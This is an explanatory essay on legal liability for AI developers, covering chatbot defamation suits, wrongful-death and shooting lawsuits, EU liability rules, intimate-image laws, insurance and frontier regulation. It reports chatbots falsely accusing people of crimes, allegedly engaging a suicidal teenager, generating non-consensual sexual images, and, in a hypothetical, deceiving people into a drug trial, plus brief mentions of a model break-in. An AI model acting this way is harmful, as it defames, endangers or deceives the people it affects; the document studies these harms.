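In a ruling more encouraging for claimants, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused on 24 July 2026 to dismiss the conservative activist Robby Starbuck's defamation lawsuit against Google, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026). Starbuck alleges that Google's AI products told users he had convictions for assault and for violating a restraining order, and made other serious accusations against him. Google did not claim that any of this was true.

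Some of the evidence was the chatbot's own output, which Starbuck said put the number of users who had received false statements about him at 2,843,917. Google objected that he could not call its AI unreliable and then rely on its figure. Adams allowed the figure because a Delaware claimant only has to allege conceivable facts at this stage, and the number might be correct. Two people had also asked Starbuck whether the accusations were true, which suggests that neither dismissed them immediately.

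Google also argued that its warnings about accuracy meant no reasonable person would rely on the output. Adams deferred that question because she could not yet tell which users had seen which warning. She distinguished Walters because the Georgia judge had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence. The two cases therefore do not conflict, and neither establishes that a warning always protects a company. In Walters, a warning defeated the claim where the reader had read it and doubted the answer, but it might not do so where a recruiter never noticed the small print.

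The July ruling is a modest victory for Starbuck, who still has to prove what Google knew. Walters also survived a motion to dismiss, in January 2024 (Ballard Spahr, *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*, 2024), but lost 16 months later. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses Starbuck's theory that the chatbot's own statements about Google can help prove actual malice. A jury would need a good reason to trust those statements, because many of the chatbot's other statements were false.

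### The same accusation in Germany

Keller could get a faster result in Germany if she mainly wanted the accusation to stop. Under section 1004 of the German Civil Code, read with section 823, she can ask for an order against whoever is violating her personality rights, which include her reputation, and she does not have to prove negligence.

Hamburg's regional court applied these rules to xAI (LG Hamburg, 2025). In August 2025 the company's chatbot, Grok, posted on X that the campaign group Campact got a large share of its income from federal funds. Campact denied receiving any state money, and xAI offered no evidence to the contrary. On 23 September the court banned xAI from repeating the claim, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The judges reasoned that xAI had adopted the statement as its own by presenting it on Grok's account. They did not accept that readers discount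 what an AI writes, because Grok described its statements as based on facts, which would probably lead readers to give them extra weight.

Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* notes that the court had authority over the American company because the post was in German, for German readers and about a German association.

LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, issued a fuller decision on 28 May 2026. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, had associated two publishing companies with fraud and subscription traps. None of the linked web pages connected the publishers with the dubious firms in the summary. The court held that the summary was Google's own statement and prohibited most of the claims the publishers had objected to.

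Google argued that it was just running a search engine, which German courts normally hold liable only after someone reports an obvious violation. The judges disagreed for three reasons. Google can compare a summary with its sources without contacting the people who wrote them. People can use the web without AI summaries. And if Google were not liable, the publishers might have nobody to sue, because the linked sites had never made the accusation.

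The judges also held that users' ability to check the links did not excuse Google. The summary was understandable on its own and did not warn that it might be unreliable, so users had little reason to check. A prominent warning in the summary might have helped Google more than the public's general knowledge that AI makes mistakes.

Both German decisions are interim orders, and neither court awarded compensation. The Munich judges left open whether a company has to check a statement only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained by email and through Google's online form. To recover her 30,000, Keller would have to prove fault, which would be easiest if the company had ignored her complaint. As an individual, she could also use EU data protection law to demand that the company correct or erase false data about her. The Munich publishers could not, because that law does not protect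 companies.

### The same accusation in England

English law is the most favourable to Keller on fault, because being careful is not in itself a defence for a statement's main publisher. She would have to show that the statement reached at least one other person, referred to her and caused or was likely to cause serious harm to her reputation. A lost job would be good evidence of serious harm. The publisher would then have to prove that the accusation was true or establish another defence.

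It is less clear whether the developer counts as that publisher. The developer could argue that it only runs software and that the recruiter's prompt produced the statement. An English judge would not have to follow the Munich court, but could find its ruling persuasive, since the company designed the system and only the company can change it. A warning would matter if an ordinary reader, taking the system's answer as a whole, would not have believed the accusation.

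Keller would also have to bring an American company before an English court. Under the Defamation Act 2013, a judge can hear a claim against a defendant based abroad only if satisfied that England is clearly the most appropriate place for it. Even if she won, she might have trouble collecting damages. The SPEECH Act, a US law of 2010, stops American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments unless the claimant would also have won under American free-speech standards, or the foreign law protects speech as well as American law does. This matters less if the company has money in Britain.

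| Question in Keller's case | United States | Germany | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does she have to prove fault? | Yes, at least negligence | Not for an order to stop; yes for compensation | No, if the company is the main publisher |
| Who proves whether the accusation is true? | Usually Keller | The company | The company |
| Does a general warning protect the company? | It helped in Walters; undecided in Starbuck | The Munich court rejected a similar argument | Only if readers would not believe the accusation |
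| Main difficulty | Proving carelessness | Getting money as well as an order | Enforcing a judgment against an American company |

If the developer offered the same chatbot in all three countries, it could be liable in England, have to stop in Germany and owe nothing in the United States. The Paris Call does not specify which of these results its signatories want.

### Deaths and violence after chatbot conversations

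Since late 2024, families have sued over much worse harm. They usually argue that the chatbot is a defective product, so these cases focus on how the company designed the system rather than on whether a statement was false.

The case that established this approach concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot made by Character Technologies. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design had caused the death.

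Raine v. OpenAI was still unresolved in 2026. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents told CBS News, in *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death*, that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide about 1,300 times in its conversations with him. If correct, this is evidence that OpenAI could have detected the danger, but not that ChatGPT's design caused the death. OpenAI denies responsibility. In a court filing quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it attributed the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT.

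The strength of that defence depends on what was foreseeable. A company that offers a chatbot to teenagers can expect some of them to be in distress. OpenAI would have a stronger defence if a user had deliberately worked around a safeguard that protected nearly everybody else.

The claims over the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, could extend a developer's duties to people who never used its product. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people there and then herself. OpenAI had closed her account in June 2025 for breaking its rules on violent content, but did not tell the police because it saw no imminent and credible risk. She opened a second account. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the authorities.

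Victims' families filed seven lawsuits that month, and survivors filed thirty more in September, according to The New York Times (2026). The province and a school district are also suing. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reported that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the September lawsuits, saying the company had walked away from mediation.

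American law does not generally require anyone to warn of another person's violence. The best-known exception came in 1976, when California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens someone may have to take steps to protect the potential victim. The claimants need a court to recognise a similar duty for OpenAI, which read a user's messages, thought them serious enough to close the account, and had information that nobody else had.

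Causation is also difficult to prove. A claimant generally has to show that the defendant's failure more likely than not caused the harm. The families would normally lose if jurors thought a warning had a 40% chance of preventing the attack, and recover in full if they thought it had a 60% chance. The conversations may help settle the question. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep them sealed, allowing only one name and practical instructions for making weapons to stay sealed. The uncensored complaints are due on 8 December.

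OpenAI wants the Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits dismissed, arguing that they belong in Canada, where the witnesses are (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). British Columbia wants its suit to stay in California because OpenAI's chat logs and internal reviews are in the United States (Capriel, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*, 2026). In a copyright case, OpenAI argued the opposite, that Canadian news publishers should sue it in the United States, but Ontario's Court of Appeal disagreed (Oyen Wiggs Green & Mutala, *Goliath v. Goliath*, 2026).

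*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately on 14 October, in complaints that share long identical passages. Two days later Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents claimants, announced three more lawsuits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. The number of lawsuits is evidence of how many people believe chatbots harmed them, but courts have not yet decided whether the companies must pay.

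### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make some of these claims easier. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Liability is strict, so a claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the company was careless.

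Suppose a company launches a chatbot in the EU in January 2027. It gives a patient in Lyon advice like that described by Wan's parents, and she then has a seizure. If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. The court can also presume that the chatbot was defective, or that the defect caused the seizure, if she shows that this is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

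The Directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and private data. It does not cover damage to reputation or purely financial loss, so Keller could not use it.

How the Directive applies to bad advice is also uncertain. According to its preamble, information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, under the old directive, that an inaccurate health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product. The tip told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot company will probably argue that its answers are like the newspaper's tip. The patient's better argument is that the defect lies in the software, which generated dangerous advice and lacked a safeguard. Timing will also cause disputes, because a chatbot available since 2023 falls under the old rules unless an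 update changes it so much that it counts as a new product.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive. It would have helped claimants get evidence about high-risk systems and let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims like Keller's therefore still depend on each country's own law. England has kept its Consumer Protection Act of 1987, which is based on the old European rules, and it is doubtful whether software alone counts as a product under that Act.

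In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over unsafe design or inadequate warnings. An earlier bill from Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have removed any Section 230 protection against claims about generative AI, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The AI LEAD Act will lapse too if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027.

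### Laws on generated intimate images

Legislators have been much quicker to deal with sexual images of real people made without their consent, particularly after the outcry over Grok.

| Place | Rule | In force since | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish such images, real or generated | 19 May 2025 | The person who publishes them |
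| United States | The same act requires removal within 48 hours of a valid request | 19 May 2026 | Platforms that host users' content |
| England and Wales | The Online Safety Act 2023 makes it a crime to share them | 31 January 2024 | The person who shares them |
| England and Wales | The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it a crime to create them, or ask someone to, if they show an adult | 6 February 2026 | The person who creates or requests them |
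| EU | The amended AI Act bans AI systems for generating such images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Companies that supply or use the systems |

A person in England who asks an app to turn a colleague's photograph into a nude image commits an offence, even if they never show anyone the result. In the United States, the federal act applies only if they publish the image or threaten to. The EU's ban targets the company behind the app, and fines for breaking the AI Act's bans can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In their Crime and Policing Bill, British ministers also proposed criminalising tools designed to make such images.

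These laws mainly punish people and companies and do not compensate the colleague. The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue the people who make or share such images. The US Senate passed it in January 2026, but it also needed the House's approval. In the EU, a victim with a diagnosed psychological illness might be able to use the ban to support a claim under the new Product Liability Directive, since a court can presume that a product is defective if it breaks safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm.

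### What liability cannot reach

Liability gives a company a reason to be careful only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a developer is worth €200 billion, and each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that its model causes a disaster costing €2 trillion. The expected harm is €200 million a year, but the company can lose no more than it has, so its own expected loss is €20 million a year. A safeguard that removed the danger for €50 million a year would be worthwhile for society, but the company would save money by going without it.

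Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap. American law requires nuclear reactor operators to carry insurance and to share the costs of a serious accident at any reactor, up to a limit. But insurers would be reluctant to cover a €2 trillion AI disaster because they have no past losses from which to estimate the risk. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become uninsurable catastrophes. This would make the company pay for the larger risk while it is still in business. His proposal works only if somebody has already suffered compensable harm, and a break-in during a test may do too little damage to justify a lawsuit.

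Some victims will never find out who harmed them. Keller learned of the accusation only because the recruiter told her, and another employer might have rejected her without giving a reason. A hospital that suffers a cyberattack may recover the malicious software without being able to tell which model wrote it. If five developers' models are equally likely to have written it, the chance that any one of them did is 20%, too low for the hospital to win under the usual rule. California's Supreme Court faced a similar problem in 1980 and let women injured by a drug claim damages from its manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. That solution suited a drug that many companies made to the same formula, but it would be much less fair to developers whose safeguards differ.

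If volunteers publish an open model's weights for free and somebody uses the model to make intimate images, the victim may have nobody to sue except an anonymous user and a group with no money. The new Product Liability Directive does not apply to free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such a model into a paid product can be liable for that product. A large developer that publishes its own weights can afford to pay damages, but it will argue that whoever removed the safeguards caused the harm.

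## Whether liability for generated content leads to wider rules

Liability can make a developer pay for a death or a false accusation, but it does not require anyone to test a model before release or report an escape. Some people hope it will lead to rules that do, because they expect duties on how companies build and test models to be easier to pass once the law holds developers responsible for what their chatbots and image tools produce. For that to be true, a wider rule has to pass partly because of liability, not just after it.

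| How liability could lead to a wider rule | What would confirm it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits bring out internal documents | Officials rely on a document from a lawsuit when they write a rule | Documents stay sealed, or companies avoid creating them |
| Insurers demand safety measures | Insurers make independent tests a condition of cover | Insurers refuse to cover AI |
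| Companies facing many laws ask for one | Developers support a binding rule about as strict as the laws it replaces | They ask only for relief from those laws |
| Legislators and regulators gain skill and allies | The people who won a liability law or case go on to win a frontier rule | The frontier rule came first, or other people won it |

### Internal documents

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial. Suppose grieving parents sue a developer and obtain an email showing that managers cut a model's safety tests from ten weeks to one. A legislator who read it might write a minimum testing period into a bill.

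Courts have made OpenAI hand over a lot of material in copyright cases. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) describes an order covering staff messages about training data and a deleted library of books. Three months later a judge upheld an order for 20 million anonymised chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). The documents went to the opposing lawyers, who usually cannot publish them.

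The best-known safety allegation is that OpenAI compressed months of tests on its GPT-4o model into one week. It appears in Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and in many earlier complaints. OpenAI answered in the Raine case that it had tested the model thoroughly. The Carrier complaint quotes an employee about a launch party planned before anyone knew whether the model was safe, but The Washington Post had published that quotation in July 2024. The lawyers got it from journalists, so it is poor evidence that lawsuits uncover information nobody else can.

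The car industry provides better evidence. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* cites research showing that private lawsuits helped to start safety recalls. But American car makers already had a federal regulator that could order a recall. If a damaging email about a frontier model came to light, there would be no such regulator to act on it, because Congress has not created one.

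Companies can also keep evidence from the public. OpenAI (2025) submitted chat transcripts in the Raine case under seal, and most became public only because the family chose to unseal them. In another case, OpenAI accused xAI of telling staff to use self-deleting messages (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Accuses Musk's xAI of Destroying Evidence in Court Fight*, 2026).

Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, argues that liability could discourage developers from testing their models. If a developer tests whether its chatbot encourages suicide and finds that it sometimes does, a claimant can use the result to prove that the company knew. The developer can cite the same test as proof of care, but it may decide that not testing is safest. Regulators would then have less information than they had before liability.

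### Insurers

An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, which is why property insurers give discounts for sprinklers. But many insurers are trying to avoid covering AI risks altogether.

Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued three exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported that by July more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions, although nobody knew how many had added them to policies. W. R. Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. One reason is the volume of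 litigation. The insurance broker Gallagher counted nearly eleven times as many AI-related lawsuits in 2025 as in 2021.

These exclusions mostly affect ordinary businesses that use AI, while frontier developers have trouble buying enough cover at all. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks. One source thought the true figure was much lower, and all agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible claims. $300 million would be a fifth of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which the company is reportedly paying partly from its own funds, according to EconoFact.

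Some insurers may charge for the risk instead of excluding it, and a start-up called Testudo already plans to do so (S&P Global). A bank that loses insurance cover for its chatbot might also press the developer for better test results. So far, though, insurers have mostly excluded the risk, which counts against the idea that their demands will turn liability into wider rules. A legislature could change that by forbidding developers to release a powerful model without insurance, but then the insurers' demands would result from a wider rule rather than lead to one.

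### Companies that want a single law

Developers have repeatedly asked for uniform law. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to shield companies from state AI laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. That August, it urged California's governor to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Anthropic also preferred a federal law, but supported California's bill without waiting for one.

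By 2026 the companies were accepting stricter duties. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois act and its yearly audits, and OpenAI backed a federal bill to put evaluators inside laboratories. This is fairly good evidence that developers facing several laws will support a binding one. But the laws that worried them were mainly frontier safety statutes. They had little reason to expect a federal testing law to end lawsuits over defamation or suicide, unless Congress also gave them protection from those lawsuits.

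In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify developers who opt in. Certified developers would be protected from liability when customers misuse their models. If a criminal used a certified model to attack a hospital, the hospital could not recover its losses from the developer on the basis of that misuse. Fear of lawsuits would lead developers to join a safety scheme, but some victims would lose their claims. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how demanding the certificate is, since a developer that could choose a lenient certifier would give up very little in return for the protection.

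### Officials and their allies

Officials sometimes use general legal powers to investigate incidents involving frontier AI. In August 2026 the Alabama Attorney General (2026) ordered OpenAI to produce documents under a state consumer protection law. The subpoena defines an event of July 2026, apparently the break-in at Hugging Face. The office, which normally pursues misleading sales practices, was therefore investigating a model that had not been on sale. If its staff learn how developers contain their tests, they could help draft a better reporting rule, but this has not happened yet.

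In Congress the same people work on liability for generated content and on rules for frontier developers. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced their bill on Section 230 in June 2023 and proposed licences for advanced models three months later. In September 2025 Hawley sponsored a product liability bill with one colleague and, with Blumenthal, a bill for compulsory federal evaluation of advanced systems. None of these became law. The short gaps suggest that the senators were worried about both problems from the start, rather than being led from one to the other by success. California's governor signed the frontier act two weeks before a law on companion chatbots, so the wider rules came first there, contrary to the claim.

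Lawyers have become more skilled at suing technology companies. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta and Google had negligently designed Instagram and YouTube to be addictive. A lawyer quoted in Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown* thought a new complaint against OpenAI borrowed the same theory. So far this has extended liability from one product to another but has not created a duty to test frontier models.

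### How a narrow rule could get in the way

A narrow rule on generated content might instead make wider rules less likely. A parliament that spends a year on fake nude images has less time to regulate frontier models. Voters who see their government punish one company may think the government has dealt with AI. Politicians may also offer a popular ban in exchange for weaker rules on other uses of AI.

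Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that individual readers can worry about present and future harms together, but parliaments have limited time to address both. Two episodes in 2026 are a better test, because each produced a narrow rule or remedy and left the wider question open.

### The Grok image affair

In late 2025 people began using xAI's chatbot Grok to "undress" photographs of women and children and post the results on X. The governments' responses came quickly:

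| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 5 January 2026 | Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, asks X for an explanation by 9 January |
| Early January | The European Commission orders X to keep its Grok documents until the end of 2026; X limits the image tool to paying users |
| 10 January | Indonesia blocks Grok |
| 11 January | Malaysia blocks it |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
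| By 20 January | X announces that it has blocked users from making such images; France, Australia and India have also acted |
| 26 January | The Commission opens an investigation |

The dates come mainly from Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images*, Global Government Forum's *Governments take action against Grok AI tool over sexualised images* (2026) and The Herald's *Elon Musk's Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026).

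In these first weeks the authorities mostly acted separately. Ofcom used the Online Safety Act, under which it can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. The Commission asked whether X had assessed and reduced risks as EU platform law requires. French prosecutors added the images to an existing criminal investigation, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Global backlash over Grok-generated explicit deepfakes*. The clearest contact between authorities was inside the EU, where Ireland's regulator discussed the reports with the Commission (Law Society of Ireland's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026)).

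Malaysia blocked Grok a day after Indonesia did. Its officials had probably started before Indonesia acted, since a day is little time to prepare a block, though they may have copied Indonesia. A decision that cites another government's reasoning or reuses its legal text would be proof of copying.

In this affair, separate governments put effective pressure on one company, which changed its product within weeks. They needed no common institution because they objected to the same images and X could block those images for everybody. Testing an unreleased model for hacking skills is harder to coordinate, since governments cannot see the problem for themselves and may disagree about how serious it is.

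There is little sign that the Grok affair led to frontier rules. France and Britain signed the Paris Call ten months later, and Australia signed the Call for Control. India signed neither at its launch. Norway and Finland, which led the Call for Control, are not among the states that Global Government Forum names as having acted on Grok. There is also little sign that the affair prevented wider rules. Britain brought its offence of creating intimate images into force in February and still had no timetable for a frontier bill in December, but ministers were already delaying that bill before the Grok images appeared.

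### The Omnibus trade-off in the EU

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI amended the AI Act to ban systems for making intimate images without consent. It also postponed the Act's duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or assesses creditworthiness. For most stand-alone systems, these duties moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

A new ban helps protect a woman in Madrid whose colleague uses an app to make a nude image of her. But if faulty software rejects a man there for a job in January 2027, he will not yet have the protection that the original timetable would have given him.

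The wish to delay the high-risk duties cannot have come from the ban, which complicates the apparent trade between them. The Commission published its Omnibus proposal on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, before the Grok affair became a scandal. Lawmakers added the ban during the negotiations, when the public was angry and a suitable bill was already before them.

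Lawmakers were also short of time. Talks failed on 29 April, and governments gave their final approval on 29 June. The law was published on 24 July, nine days before the high-risk duties would have started, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026). Under that pressure, some members of the European Parliament may have found the delay easier to accept because the same law contained the ban. Parliaments often combine unrelated changes in one law, so confirming this would take evidence such as an account from a negotiator who accepted the delay in return for the ban.

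Industry had its own reasons to want the delay. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* calls the deal the first significant rollback of EU digital regulation and attributes an exemption for machinery to lobbying by Germany's chancellor, Siemens and ASML. If that is right, the EU would probably have relaxed the rules on machinery even if nobody had misused Grok.

Frontier developers gained much less. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August as planned, and that the Omnibus expanded the AI Office's role in enforcement. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake the law for a broad pause. The Omnibus therefore shows that a ban on one kind of content can pass together with weaker protection for other people, but it is not an example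 of liability or content rules weakening the duties on frontier models.

### Oil spills and nuclear power

Two older international agreements allow a longer test of whether liability leads to wider rules, although they dealt with physical damage, not content. In both of the industries they covered, governments agreed on who would pay for an accident before agreeing on some of the most important safety rules.

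The tanker *Torrey Canyon* hit a reef off Cornwall on 18 March 1967 while carrying nearly 120,000 tonnes of crude oil, and the oil reached British and French beaches. Existing treaties covered ship safety and the deliberate dumping of oil, but they did not settle who should pay for a spill of this size. The liability convention of 1969 required shipowners to pay for pollution without proof of fault, up to a limit based on the ship's size. Owners of ships carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil had to have insurance, and member states had to demand it even from ships registered in non-member states that entered their ports.

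Countries agreed on liability rules for nuclear power because companies did not want to build or supply reactors if one disaster could bankrupt them, and insurers would cover only part of the risk. No single accident prompted the agreements. Western European states signed the Paris Convention in 1960, and a wider group adopted the Vienna Convention in 1963. Under both, the reactor's operator is liable without fault and must carry insurance, but its total liability can be capped. Suppliers are largely protected from liability. The rules were meant both to compensate victims and to let the industry grow.

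| Step | Oil tankers | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier safety rules | Treaties on ship safety from 1914 and on dumping oil from 1954 | National licences, for example in the United States from 1954 and Britain from 1959 |
| Liability agreement | 1969; in force 1975 | 1960 and 1963; in force 1968 and 1977 |
| Later safety agreement | The MARPOL pollution treaty of 1973, revised in 1978 after more tanker accidents; in force 1983 | The Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994, after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986; in force 1996 |
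| Gap between first liability agreement and later safety agreement | 4 years | 34 years |

Liability rules came after the first safety rules in both industries and before later, stricter ones. The oil case better supports the claim that liability leads to wider rules, because the liability convention and the MARPOL pollution treaty came close together and the same UN shipping agency handled both. The agency had set up a legal committee to deal with the *Torrey Canyon* spill, so officials gained skill and contacts. But the spill also directly created demand for pollution rules, and governments might have written MARPOL without the liability convention.

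The nuclear case is a poor example of liability leading to wider rules. The safety treaty came thirty-four years after the liability agreement, so the agreement is unlikely to have caused it. Chernobyl is a much better explanation. Within five months of that accident, governments had adopted a separate treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents. Within individual countries, though, liability and safety rules went together. Britain's 1959 act covered both licences and insurance.

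Governments could copy the oil convention's port rule. The EU, for example, could require insurance from any developer that sells a frontier model there, wherever the developer is based. Governments could also start negotiating on liability under the Paris Call's accountability clause without waiting for agreement on tests. But the precedents give them no reason to expect tests to follow automatically.

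### Liability as the main tool, and its critics

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability should be the main way of governing AI, rather than mainly a step towards other rules. A developer profits from a risky model while strangers bear much of the danger, so he thinks the law should make the developer pay for that danger. The developer would then look for the cheapest way to reduce it, including methods that no regulator has thought of.

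For catastrophes that would bankrupt the company, he relies on punitive damages for near misses. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them each suffer harm worth $100,000. The court finds that releasing the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion:

- Ordinary compensation is 100 × $100,000 = $10 million.
- The expected cost of the catastrophe is 0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion.
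- Each participant receives an extra $20 million, so that the developer pays for the whole risk.

The extra damages are 200 times the ordinary ones. American courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. A legislature could remove the malice or recklessness requirement but not the constitutional limit. The award also depends on the jurors' estimate of the chance of catastrophe, which nobody can measure well. If they put it at 0.02%, the extra damages fall to $200 million. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same kind of estimate, usually before any failure has given them evidence. That is a fair answer about uncertainty, but a regulator can correct a mistaken threshold the next year, while a company has to pay the damages even if the jury's estimate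 was wrong.

He would also require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous abilities. A developer could not release a model unless an insurer or its own investors agreed to cover the risk. This would work as a wider rule, because the insurer would in effect decide whether the model is released. After the exclusions of 2026, the requirement might also stop releases that a government regulator would have allowed.

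Weil was responding to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), which proposed using liability to fill gaps until proper regulation exists. Ramakrishnan has since developed the case against strict liability. Suppose a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability, the company loses everything in either disaster, so it has no reason to choose the safer release. If it is liable only for carelessness, it might survive by choosing the safer release, because a jury might find that it had been careful enough. Weil's damages for near misses would restore some of the incentive under strict liability if a smaller failure came first.

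Ramakrishnan warns that a company already facing a ruinous verdict might take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate dangers and let independent people check their work before anyone is hurt.

Kierans, Rittichier and Sonsayar (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, add that outsiders know too little about developers' tests to establish who is responsible for harm. They propose safety records like those required in other dangerous industries. If they are right, a wider rule on documentation has to come before liability can work well, which is the reverse of the claim that liability leads to wider rules. Fathom, a group that promotes a different way of governing AI, objects that juries would judge technical decisions years later, after the field had moved on. This is a good reason to publish standards in advance,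 since a jury could then ask whether the company had met the standard of the time.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators could link the two approaches directly by increasing the damages for any developer that harmed someone and had not employed credible independent evaluators. Developers could still refuse the evaluators, but they would risk paying more. Allied governments could adopt the same provision and agree on who counts as independent. Weil sees a further need for international agreement, because a judgment has little effect if the developer's home courts will not enforce it. He doubts that the United States and China could agree to enforce each other's judgments. Agreement would be easier among the allies, although American free speech law would still block some defamation awards.

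### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

The parents of a teenager who died after talking to a chatbot and a scientist who fears losing control of AI may both want independent tests. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, argue that people with such different concerns can campaign together without settling which danger matters more. They borrow the term "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. Such an agreement suits cases where people need to act soon and are unlikely to resolve their deeper disagreement first.

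Stix and Maas think that rival groups competing for officials' attention can damage both causes, because officials begin to see them as lobbies. They contrast public quarrels over nanotechnology in the early 2000s with scientists' cooperation on genetic engineering in 1975 and on missile defence before the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Three selected cases cannot prove that unity causes success, since governments may have had their own reasons to act, but they are reasonable examples of people with different aims supporting the same measure.

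The idea helps explain why a ban on fake nude images does so little to advance frontier rules. The scientist gets nothing from the ban, so it gives the two groups no reason to keep working together. A duty to let outsiders test models, or to protect whistleblowers, would help both groups.

Such agreements can break down when circumstances change, and reaching one too early may end a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. Stix and Maas worry most about agreements on vague principles, such as "responsible AI", which require no particular action. Incident reporting is a good test of whether campaigners can avoid such agreements. All of them can support "reporting serious incidents", but the three American state laws define incidents so narrowly that a single teenager's suicide would not normally have to be reported. The scientist would need the parents' votes, but they would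 have no reason to support a common rule that copied those definitions.
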